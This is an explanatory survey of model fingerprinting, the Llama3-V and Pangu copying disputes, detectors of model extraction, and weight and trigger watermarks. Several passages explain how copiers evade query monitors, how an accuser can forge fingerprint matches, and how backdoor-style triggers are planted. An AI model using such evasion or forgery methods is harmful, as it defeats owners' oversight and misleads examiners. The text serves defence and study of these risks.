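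Zhang and colleagues reordered the hidden units of OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The reordering changed the query weights by a total of about 2.7 million but changed no logit by more than 0.0001. The SELF distance between the two versions was 0.005.

They also compared Llama 2 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with their known descendants and with ten independent models each. Quantized copies were at most 0.02 away from the originals, and Code Llama was 12.7 away from Llama 2. The furthest descendant, a programming version of Qwen, was 21.0 away, while the closest independent model was 34.5 away. In a separate pruning test, a version of Llama 2 cut from 7 billion to 1.3 billion weights was 23.3 away from the original, just under the threshold.

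A larger benchmark contained 65 models from seven families. With false positives held to 1%, SELF detected 97.9% of the related models, an earlier HuRef score that also ignores reordering detected 88.8%, and REEF, a method that compares neuron outputs, detected 62.7%. SELF's overall accuracy of 99.6% is probably slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on this benchmark.

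SELF can't detect when a model has been copied by training another model on its outputs. FuseLLM-7B started as Llama 2 7B and was then also trained on the output probabilities of OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. Its SELF distance from Llama 2 was 0.44, but its distances from OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B were 56.5 and 44.6, well into the range for independent models.

### How an accuser can fake a match

HuRef's order-free score depends on a piece of input text as well as the weights, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can exploit this. They tested whether an accuser with Llama 2 7B could make Qwen1.5-7B, an unrelated model, look like a copy of it. Their genetic algorithm started with random strings of tokens, changed some tokens, kept the strings that gave the highest similarity scores, and combined them into new strings. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%,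 although neither model had changed.

REEF can produce misleading scores even if the accuser uses ordinary text. For Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, REEF's similarity score was 0.20 on a set of factual questions but 0.68 on film reviews. An accuser could report only the score on film reviews. SELF prevents this cheating because it uses no input text, but it needs both models' weights.

### Fingerprints from refusals

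Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, test whether one model was derived from another by comparing how the two respond internally to harmful requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests, and this training leaves a recognizable direction in the model's activations, the numbers its neurons output. Xu and Sheng collected about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. In each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompts in each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then scaled the results to the same length and averaged them over the middle 90% of layers to get the model's fingerprint. Two fingerprints score 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they have nothing in common.

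The test matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. The models had been quantized, fine-tuned, merged or given small trained add-ons called adapters. Eight independent models scored between −0.02 and 0.03 against one another. The result looks less impressive because HuRef and REEF were also right every time in a smaller comparison of 48 derived models. That comparison was too easy to show which method is best.

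A pruned model scored only about 0.3 against other models descended from the same Llama model. Two models with their safety training removed scored about 0.5. Both results are above the 0.2 cutoff that Xu and Sheng suggest, but they picked it after seeing such scores.

The paper doesn't test attacks aimed at the fingerprint itself, and a simple one should work. Reordering the hidden units, as in the OPT-1.3B experiment, also shuffles the entries of the refusal fingerprint. The fingerprint's score against the original would probably fall close to zero, while the model's answers stayed the same. An examiner would have to match up the units before comparing the fingerprints.

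### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. They said it rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4V and could be trained for under $500. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user pzc163 accused them of copying MiniCPM, a model by the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. The two projects had the same structure and nearly the same code, with variables renamed. They also shared special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined for its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

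MiniCPM's developers replied in the same thread that the Llama3-V weights ran in MiniCPM's code once they had renamed the parameters. They also tested several models on 1,000 images of ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo, which they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers on 87% of the images, while no other pair of models overlapped at all. MiniCPM made 236 errors and Llama3-V made 194, with 182 in common. A version of MiniCPM with noise added to its weights behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

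Llama3-V's developers at first said they had taken the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model, but pzc163 replied that the earlier file was different. According to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), the two Stanford students apologised on X on 3 June and admitted they had not credited the Chinese researchers. Global Times quotes an apology for "not doing the full diligence to verify" the work's novelty. China Daily reported that the third member had made his X account private.

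The apology does not admit that anyone copied weights, but the technical evidence is very strong. An independent team could have copied the code and tokenizer and still trained its own weights, but its model could hardly have learned to read characters from unpublished images, let alone to misread them in the same way.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a small part of its weights for each token. HonestAGI suspected upcycling, in which a developer converts an ordinary model into this form and trains it further instead of starting from scratch.

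*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes HonestAGI's method, which reduces each attention matrix to its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out its weights are. This gives one number per layer for each of four kinds of matrix. The method then measures how closely these numbers rise and fall together from layer to layer in two models. Between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches between models with publicly known ties, including an upcycled Qwen model and its original.

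Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu did not come from "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei's code did contain an Alibaba copyright notice, the journalist Zhang reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025), and the company answered that it follows open-source licences and marks the code it reuses. The notice shows that Huawei reused code, but it is little evidence of where the weights came from.

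The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix doesn't change their standard deviation, so two matrices can match on it and have nothing else in common. Correlations across layers are also easy to get by accident. If one model's values over four layers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another's are 10, 11, 12 and 14, the correlation is 0.98 because both rise. Models with similar designs and training recipes may well share such trends. On its project page, which sweetsky123 reposted in *LLM-Fingerprint* after the original disappeared, HonestAGI concedes that one or two kinds of overlap can be coincidence, but argues that Pangu has too many, since other parts of the two models also match. But several matches may share one cause, so they don't count as separate evidence.

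People argued for days over the bare figure of 0.927 until someone showed it alongside the scores of unrelated pairs. For this reason, *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for tracing model ancestry, always reports a pair's score together with those of unrelated pairs. Compared with unrelated pairs, the Pangu score is unusual and justifies a closer look, but 12 models are a small sample for estimating how often independent models score this high.

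Anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, later alleged that the company had trained competitors' models further, according to a DIGITIMES report on the resignation of the director of the lab responsible for Pangu. HonestAGI had received similar messages but couldn't confirm who sent them. Huawei and Alibaba have both released the models' weights, so outsiders can check the claim without either company's help. Unrelated models would be much less likely to match by coincidence on a test such as SELF, which keeps hundreds of numbers per layer instead of four.

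## Spotting extraction in the query traffic

Training a copy takes thousands to millions of queries, all of which pass through the owner's servers, so the owner has a chance to notice the copying while it is under way. The owner can also make every answer less useful for training. Both approaches make the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

### PRADA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described one of the first general detectors. It measures how far apart a client's queries are, rather than judging each query alone. Copiers with few real images often make more by altering the ones they have by a fixed amount, so many of the distances are nearly equal. An honest client's images differ by varying amounts, and the distances between them roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

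PRADA handles each new image as follows:

1. It finds the class the model gave the image and measures the distance to the client's stored images of that class. For pictures, this is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.
2. It adds the smallest of these distances to a list.
3. It stores the image for later comparisons only if that smallest distance is above a threshold, which is the average for the stored images minus one standard deviation. Near-duplicates therefore don't fill up the memory.
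4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W for the rest.
5. It raises an alarm if W is below a limit that the owner has chosen.

W measures how well a set of numbers fits a normal distribution. It is at most 1, and low values mean a poor fit:

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)².

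The x_(i) are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the a_i are constants. For five distances, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646.

| | Distances | Top of the fraction | Bottom | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9.87 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| Copier | 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 15.90 | 28.8 | 0.55 |

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They simulated 30 honest clients who each sent 6,000 images, and counted each block of 50 queries that raised an alert as a false alarm. On the digits, limits of 0.95 and 0.96 gave no false alarms. PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries, soon after the copier had used up 100 real images and switched to invented ones. It took 5,560 queries to catch a third attack, which started with random images, but that attack is a slow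 way to copy a network.

PRADA did less well on the traffic signs. With a limit of 0.87, it gave no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. At 0.90, it missed the same attack and gave false alarms in 0.6% of blocks, or about 0.7 per honest client over 6,000 queries. At 0.94, it caught all four attacks but often gave false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign several times as it drove closer. Real customers might well send such pictures.

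A copier who knows the limit can add useless queries until the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself uses. A bigger weakness is that PRADA relies on the copier sending synthetic images. In the Knockoff Nets attack, the copier sends ordinary photographs instead. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, simulated this attack and found PRADA insensitive to it.

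### Comparing queries with normal traffic

Another kind of detector compares a client's queries with the queries or data the owner expects. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which uses a small network to reduce each image to 32 numbers, then compares a client's last 100 images with the owner's training images. On three image tasks, a single threshold flagged every kind of attacker in the main tests, including one who sent ImageNet photographs. It also accepted honest clients who sent related pictures of things the classifier had never learned, such as unfamiliar traffic signs.

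Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, apply a similar comparison to language models. They take a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Like VarDetect, they then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within normal traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two.

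An owner can look for extraction by comparing a window of queries with a sample of normal traffic. Two queries have a similarity near 1 if their embeddings are close and near 0 if they are far apart. The test adds the average similarity within the window to the average within the normal sample, then subtracts twice the average between the two. For a window of ordinary queries, all three averages are about the same, say 0.5, and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. A copier's queries might resemble one another more (0.8) and normal traffic less (0.4), which gives 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. To set the alarm threshold, the owner compares samples of normal traffic with each other 1,000 times and picks the value that 95% of the results stay below, which requires no examples of attacks.

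The table gives the average results over 14 pairings of a copier's queries with normal ones.

| Copier's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

On the same kind of text, PRADA in its original form raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers, which is no better than chance.

A real service would probably have a false-alarm rate above 0.3%, because the honest test queries came from the same collections as the reference traffic, while real customers change what they ask about. Even at 0.3%, an owner who checks 10,000 windows a day would get about 30 false alarms. The method also needs reference traffic that contains no copiers' queries. When 5% of the reference queries came from a copier, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and caught only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of the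 queries were a copier's.

The detector also caught copying more often in larger windows. In a test on five of the pairings, where 5% of the queries in a window came from copying, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but 1.2% of windows of 100.

### Queries that look ordinary

All these detectors need the copier's queries to differ from honest ones. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) showed how much detection depends on this difference. They trained a filter to classify each image separately as similar or dissimilar to the owner's training data, and tested it on a copier who sent ImageNet photographs.

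| The owner's classifier | Copier's images flagged | Honest images let through |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% |
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 63% | 56% |

The filter was little better than guessing for everyday objects because ImageNet contains many of the same objects. The 93% for birds also means the filter would stop 7 of every 100 legitimate queries.

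A copier who knows what the classifier is for can collect unlabelled images of the right kind. The copier's queries then look like anyone else's, and this kind of filter can identify them no better than chance. Atli and colleagues argue that every method that looks for unusual inputs has this limit, and conclude that a well-prepared copier can extract a complex classifier without being noticed. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also warns that monitors such as PRADA may fail against copiers who imitate ordinary queries.

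Detection is also harder when a copier spreads queries over many accounts. PRADA and VarDetect each need about 100 queries from one client before they can produce a result, and Juuti and colleagues concede that a copier with enough accounts can get past PRADA. Atli and colleagues' filter avoids this problem because it keeps no record of clients. Owners could also make extra accounts expensive by charging each one in advance for more than 100,000 queries, but that would shut out small customers.

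### Returning less, or something slightly wrong

If an owner can't tell copiers from customers, the remaining option is to change what everyone receives. The simplest change is to return only the top class. Atli and colleagues measured how this affects copiers who query the model with unrelated photographs.

| Source model | Classes | Source accuracy | Copy trained on all probabilities | Copy trained on the top class |
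|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retina scans | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Returning only the top class hinders copiers most when there are many classes, because it then leaves out more of the information in the probabilities. It hinders copiers with good images much less, as Shafran and colleagues showed in their experiments.

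Withholding probabilities to hinder copying also takes them away from honest customers. A clinic that wants to send every uncertain scan to a doctor, for example, can't identify those scans from labels alone. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, add that withholding probabilities makes it harder for outsiders to examine a model. At the time, OpenAI's service returned only the top 2% of the probabilities and AI21's only the top 0.03%.

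Rounding the probabilities is a milder measure. To one decimal place, the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. Both customers and copiers can still see that the probability is split mainly between cat and dog.

The owner can also falsify the probabilities on purpose. If the top class has to stay correct, a copier can discard everything else and train on the hard label, as D-ADD points out, so the owner gains nothing over returning the label alone. Other methods allow some wrong labels. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) explains one of them, prediction poisoning, which mixes the true probabilities y with misleading ones η:

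y′ = (1 − α) · y + α · η.

Suppose η puts all the probability on "truck".

| α | cat | dog | truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | cat |
| 0.2 | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.228 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.130 | 0.518 | truck |

At 0.5, everyone who sends this photograph gets the wrong label, whether or not they are copying the model. In practice the owner chooses η to push the copier's weight adjustments as far as possible from their proper direction. Because the owner can't see the copier's network, they estimate that direction on a stand-in network.

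Mazeika and colleagues found a much faster way to calculate such changes. On CIFAR-10, they compared how much several methods damaged the copy for a given loss in the owner's accuracy. When the owner accepted 5 extra wrong answers per 100, the copy's error rate was 22.6% with prediction poisoning and 10.6% with random changes. Their own method did even more damage at most settings. Few companies would want to give their customers that many extra wrong answers to make a rival's copy 12 points worse.

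### Charging computation for each query

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make each client's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answers, which are unchanged. The service sends a piece of text, and the computer has to find an ending that makes a hash function, which scrambles text into a string of bits, produce a string starting with k zeros. The computer can only try endings one after another, which takes 2^k attempts on average, or about 1,000 for k = 10 and a million for k = 20. The service can check the solution with a single calculation.

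The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the client has learned about the model. To estimate this, the owner trains 50 to 250 models on separate parts of the training data and measures how much they disagree about each query. Stronger disagreement means that the answer reveals more about the model. The puzzles get harder as the total revealed to the client rises above an honest client's total after the same number of queries.

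These are the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | – |
| Copier with CIFAR-10 images | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Copier with other photographs | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Copier with invented images | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87.2% |

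The puzzles made the copier with other photographs wait 174 times as long. The copier with the right kind of images waited only 24% longer, about the same as the honest client, and got the best copy. Dziedzic and colleagues tuned the system so that an honest client's time at most doubles, but their honest client sends only images like the training data. A real customer with unusual images would probably face the same puzzles as the copier with other photographs.

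### Teachers that resist distillation

Owners can also build resistance into the model itself. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call the result a "nasty teacher". They first train a normal network and then a second one with the loss

cross-entropy with the true labels − ω · τ² · KL(second network, normal network).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Ma and colleagues calculate it at temperature τ and weight it by ω. The first part of the loss keeps the second network's top class correct, while the second part rewards it for giving the other classes different probabilities than the normal network does. For a picture of a dog, the second network might give "bird" nearly as much probability as "dog".

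The teacher's own accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, where it fell from 77.44% to 77.42%. The largest loss on any data set was 2.6 points. But some students lost most of their accuracy. A small network called MobileNetV2 reached 69% when it learned from the true labels alone and 3% when it also learned from the nasty teacher. Larger students lost much less.

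Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) repeated the MobileNetV2 experiment in *Distilling the Undistillable* and found a way to train the student that undid most of the damage caused by the protection.

| What the student learned from | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| True labels only | 68.90% |
| True labels and a normal teacher | 72.75% |
| True labels and a nasty teacher | 3.15% |
| The same, with Jandial and colleagues' training | 71.06% |

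Their training also helped students that had no true labels. They then proposed a stronger nasty teacher, which loses up to 2 more points of accuracy. Any nasty teacher also misleads honest customers who use the full probabilities.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports adjusting Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B so that students can't learn properly from them, while the models' own test scores stayed about the same or rose. The nasty teacher's early results looked just as good, but the defence held up less well when other researchers tried to break it.

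### What AI companies and US agencies reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a window of 1,500 queries would usually have to combine several accounts.

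Anthropic's description of the signals suggests that it examined queries across accounts. Individual prompts seemed harmless, but variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query, and says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's extraction while the company was still collecting data, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

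Anthropic wrote that it published the post to share the evidence with everyone who has a stake in the outcome, but the post contains totals and descriptions that outsiders can't check without the request logs. It includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic competes with them and also uses the post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The totals don't show how the companies used the answers. A laboratory could send 150,000 queries just to compare Claude with its own model, so the case against DeepSeek rests mainly on the requests in the prompts, such as those for the written-out reasoning behind finished answers.

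The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list, says the Chinese government was probably aware, and calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development. Checking that last claim would require the companies' training records.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but then the advisory's end date would be wrong.

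The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and to share what they find with one another. They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

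## Watermarks in weights and trigger inputs

Monitoring queries doesn't help against a copier who already has the weights, and a careful copier without them can avoid notice. An owner can also plant a watermark in a model before releasing it, then check suspect models for that watermark later. To do this, the owner can write a message into the weights or train the model to give secret answers to a few unusual inputs.

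Both methods work because a large network has far more weights than its task requires. Many settings of the weights give nearly the same accuracy, so the owner can steer training towards one that also carries a signal. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, contrast this with watermarking a photograph, where the owner can alter the finished file. Owners of models usually plant the signal during training because the effect of altering finished weights on accuracy is hard to estimate.

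### Writing bits into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a deep network. They used a convolutional layer, which scans an image with many small blocks of weights called filters. In one of their experiments, the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each. The method works as follows:

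1. The owner averages the filters position by position, which leaves 576 numbers, w. Shuffling the filters in this layer doesn't change the average.
2. The owner draws a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each averaged weight. This matrix is the key.
3. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each averaged weight by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.
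4. To write the message, the owner trains the network with an extra loss term that penalizes sums with the wrong sign.

The full loss is

E = E₀ + λ · E_R, where

E_R = −Σ_j [b_j ln y_j + (1 − b_j) ln(1 − y_j)] and y_j = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ_i X_ji w_i)).

E₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, b_j is bit j of the message, and λ sets how strongly the message influences the weights. Uchida and colleagues used λ = 0.01. Training changes the weights but not the key X.

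For a small example, take a layer with two filters of five weights each, into which the owner wants to write the message 1011.

| | Weights |
|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 |
| Filter B | 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.0 |
| Average | 0.2, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 |

The first row of the key below gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the first bit is 1.

| Row of the key | Message bit | Sum before | Bit read | Sum after one step | Bit read |
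|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, 0, 2 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0, 1, −1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, −1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |

At first the third bit is wrong, and E_R is 2.34. One training step on E_R alone changes the averages to 0.33, −0.22, 0.21, 0.28 and −0.24, which makes all four bits right and lowers E_R to 1.69. Further steps push the sums further from zero, so later changes to the weights are less likely to flip a bit. In real training, the ordinary loss also acts on the same weights.

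Uchida and colleagues embedded a 256-bit watermark in the weights of one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's error rate was 7.97%, against 8.04% without a watermark, so the watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy. All 256 bits remained intact after fine-tuning and after pruning 65% of the layer's weights, though later researchers found attacks that remove them.

With a key that tied each bit to a single averaged weight, the error rose to 8.21% and many weights clustered near 2, which a copier might notice. A random key spreads every bit over all the averages and leaves the distribution of weights almost unchanged. The message should also have fewer bits than there are averaged weights. Writing 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averages raised the error to 8.93%.

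A model trained without the key should match about half the bits of the message. The owner draws the key's rows separately and at random, so the bits read from such a model behave like fair coin tosses, and the chance that all 256 match is one in 2²⁵⁶. This holds however similar the two models are, as long as the owner chose the key without looking at the suspect model.

*DeepSigns* (2018) puts the watermark in a model's hidden activations instead of its weights. According to *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of eleven watermarking schemes, images of the same class produce activations that cluster around an average. An extra loss term shifts these averages so that a secret random matrix converts them into the watermark message. To read the message, the owner runs key images through the suspect model and records the activations, which also requires white-box access.

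### Teaching a model secret answers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) put the signal in the model's answers, where an owner can check it through a public interface. The method came from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to give a chosen wrong answer to special inputs. The trigger set was 100 abstract images, each assigned a random class, such as "automobile". An abstract image has no correct class, so an independent model should match its label only by chance.

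Each training batch contained two trigger images and 100 ordinary ones. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each trigger appeared about ten times as often as an ordinary image. The network was trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and memorized the triggers' unusual labels.

| Data set | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
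| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three other kinds of trigger. The first adds a secret mark, such as a white square, to images of one class. The second adds a fixed pattern of random noise. The third uses images unrelated to the task, such as cars for a classifier of animals. In each case, every trigger gets the same wrong label. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) patented the general approach for IBM under the title *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*.

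To test a suspect, the owner sends it the triggers and calculates the match rate from the hard labels. But this reveals the triggers to the suspect's operator, who can then retrain the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and revealing a different one at each test, although too many would damage the model's accuracy. The test also assumes that the suspect has the same classes as the source. When Adi and colleagues adapted their models to a different data set, they had to reattach the original last layer to check the triggers, which an owner can't do through a public interface.

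### How many matches are enough

A source model with ten classes and 100 random triggers should match all 100. An independent model should match about ten by luck. If the matches are independent of one another and each has a probability of 0.1, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least k matches:

P(at least k) = Σ C(100, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(100 − i), for i from k to 100,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to pick i triggers out of 100.

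| Matches out of 100 | Chance of at least this many if the suspect is independent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 13 | 20% |
| 15 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 28 | 0.00003% |

At the 5% level, the owner therefore needs 16 matches, a match rate of 16%, and 28 to meet a one-in-a-million standard. Both are far below the 100% that an unaltered copy would score, so the test can still detect a copy that has lost most of the trigger responses.

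With 1,000 classes, an independent model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each trigger by luck. If the owner tests 100 triggers, two matches are enough evidence of copying, because an independent model would get at least two only 0.5% of the time. A single match is too weak, since 9.5% of independent models would get at least one.

The result depends on the assumed chance of a match. Lukas and colleagues tested 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and fitted a normal distribution to the match rates. For triggers like Adi's, the threshold at the 5% significance level was a match rate of 15.0%, close to the binomial answer. For the noise triggers it was 48.7%, so an owner who applied the 16% threshold to them could accuse many innocent developers. The likely reason is that all the noise triggers carry the same label. If an unmarked model puts noisy images in that class,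 it matches many triggers at once, so the matches are not independent.

### Access, capacity and cost

| Watermark | Access needed to check it | What it can carry | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, marked against unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida's weight message | white-box | 256 bits in 576 averaged weights | 92.03% against 91.96% |
| Adi's triggers | black-box, hard labels | usually only "present" or "absent" | 93.81% against 93.42% |

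A watermark that carries a longer message lets an owner sell each customer a differently marked model and identify whose copy leaked. Li and colleagues note that black-box watermarks more often carry only a yes-or-no signal, because they are less expressive. In principle, 100 freely chosen labels from ten classes could encode up to 332 bits, but the owner would need to train a separate model for each message.

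The accuracy figures in the table come from the methods' inventors. Lukas and colleagues measured a loss of about one percentage point for most schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and more than three points for DeepSigns on ImageNet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) found that Adi's kind of trigger changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on each of five data sets. Part of the difference may come from training, because Lukas and colleagues added the triggers by fine-tuning a finished model. In *A comprehensive survey of watermarking techniques for copyright protection and integrity verification* (2026), Liu and Xu still listed a common evaluation protocol as future work.

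Overall accuracy can also hide damage to one class. Lukas and colleagues found that some models stopped recognizing a class after training on triggers made from altered pictures of it. On ImageNet, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, but a customer who needs that class would notice.

### Why distillation leaves both behind

A copier who fine-tunes stolen weights starts with both the message embedded in them and the memorized triggers, whereas one who trains a student on the source's answers gets no weights and normally never queries the source with the triggers.

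The student is trained only to match the source's answers. Many settings of the weights produce those answers, and nothing in the answers favours the setting that carries the owner's message. If the owner reads the student's weights with the key, about 128 of the 256 bits will match, as with any independent model. The key may not even fit a student with a different design, because it works only on a layer of a particular shape.

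The trigger labels affect the source's answers only on inputs that the copier has no reason to send. A watermark that changes ordinary answers less also transfers less to the student. Suppose the copier sends ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and trucks. A marked source labels them almost exactly as an unmarked one would, because the owner trained it to stay accurate on ordinary images. The student therefore never learns that a certain abstract image is an "automobile", and it matches only about ten of the 100 triggers.

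Hinton and colleagues trained a student model that learned to recognize 3s from the soft labels of other digits, but a student trained on a source model's labels for ordinary photographs learns little about how the source labels an abstract image.

The experiments of Lukas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. When a copier trained a new network on the source's answers to images like those the source was trained on, Uchida's message, Adi's triggers and all three of Molloy and colleagues' kinds of trigger disappeared. When the copier used photographs from an unrelated collection, the message still disappeared, but all four kinds of trigger survived. The unrelated photographs probably elicit some of the odd answers the source memorized, so the copier in effect queries it with inputs close to the triggers.

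Lee and colleagues also found uneven results when they copied watermarked CIFAR-10 classifiers using half the test images and images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers that the copy matched |
|---|---|
| Secret mark on ordinary images | 2% |
| Noise | 4% |
| Abstract images (Adi) | 24% |
| Unrelated images | 95% |

By the binomial test, an independent model would match 24 of Adi's triggers only about once in 25,000 tries, so a trace of the watermark reached that copy. Because the owner can't choose the images used for copying, watermarks designed for distillation tie the secret answers to inputs that a copier is likely to send.

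## Watermarks that pass into distilled copies

A student learns only from the source's answers, so a watermark reaches it only by changing the answers to queries the copier actually sends. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the problem with a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" when the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. With R for the ReLU function, a positive score means "yes":

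source: R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

copy, trained on answers to ordinary inputs: 0.96 R(x₁) + 1.08 R(x₂) − 1

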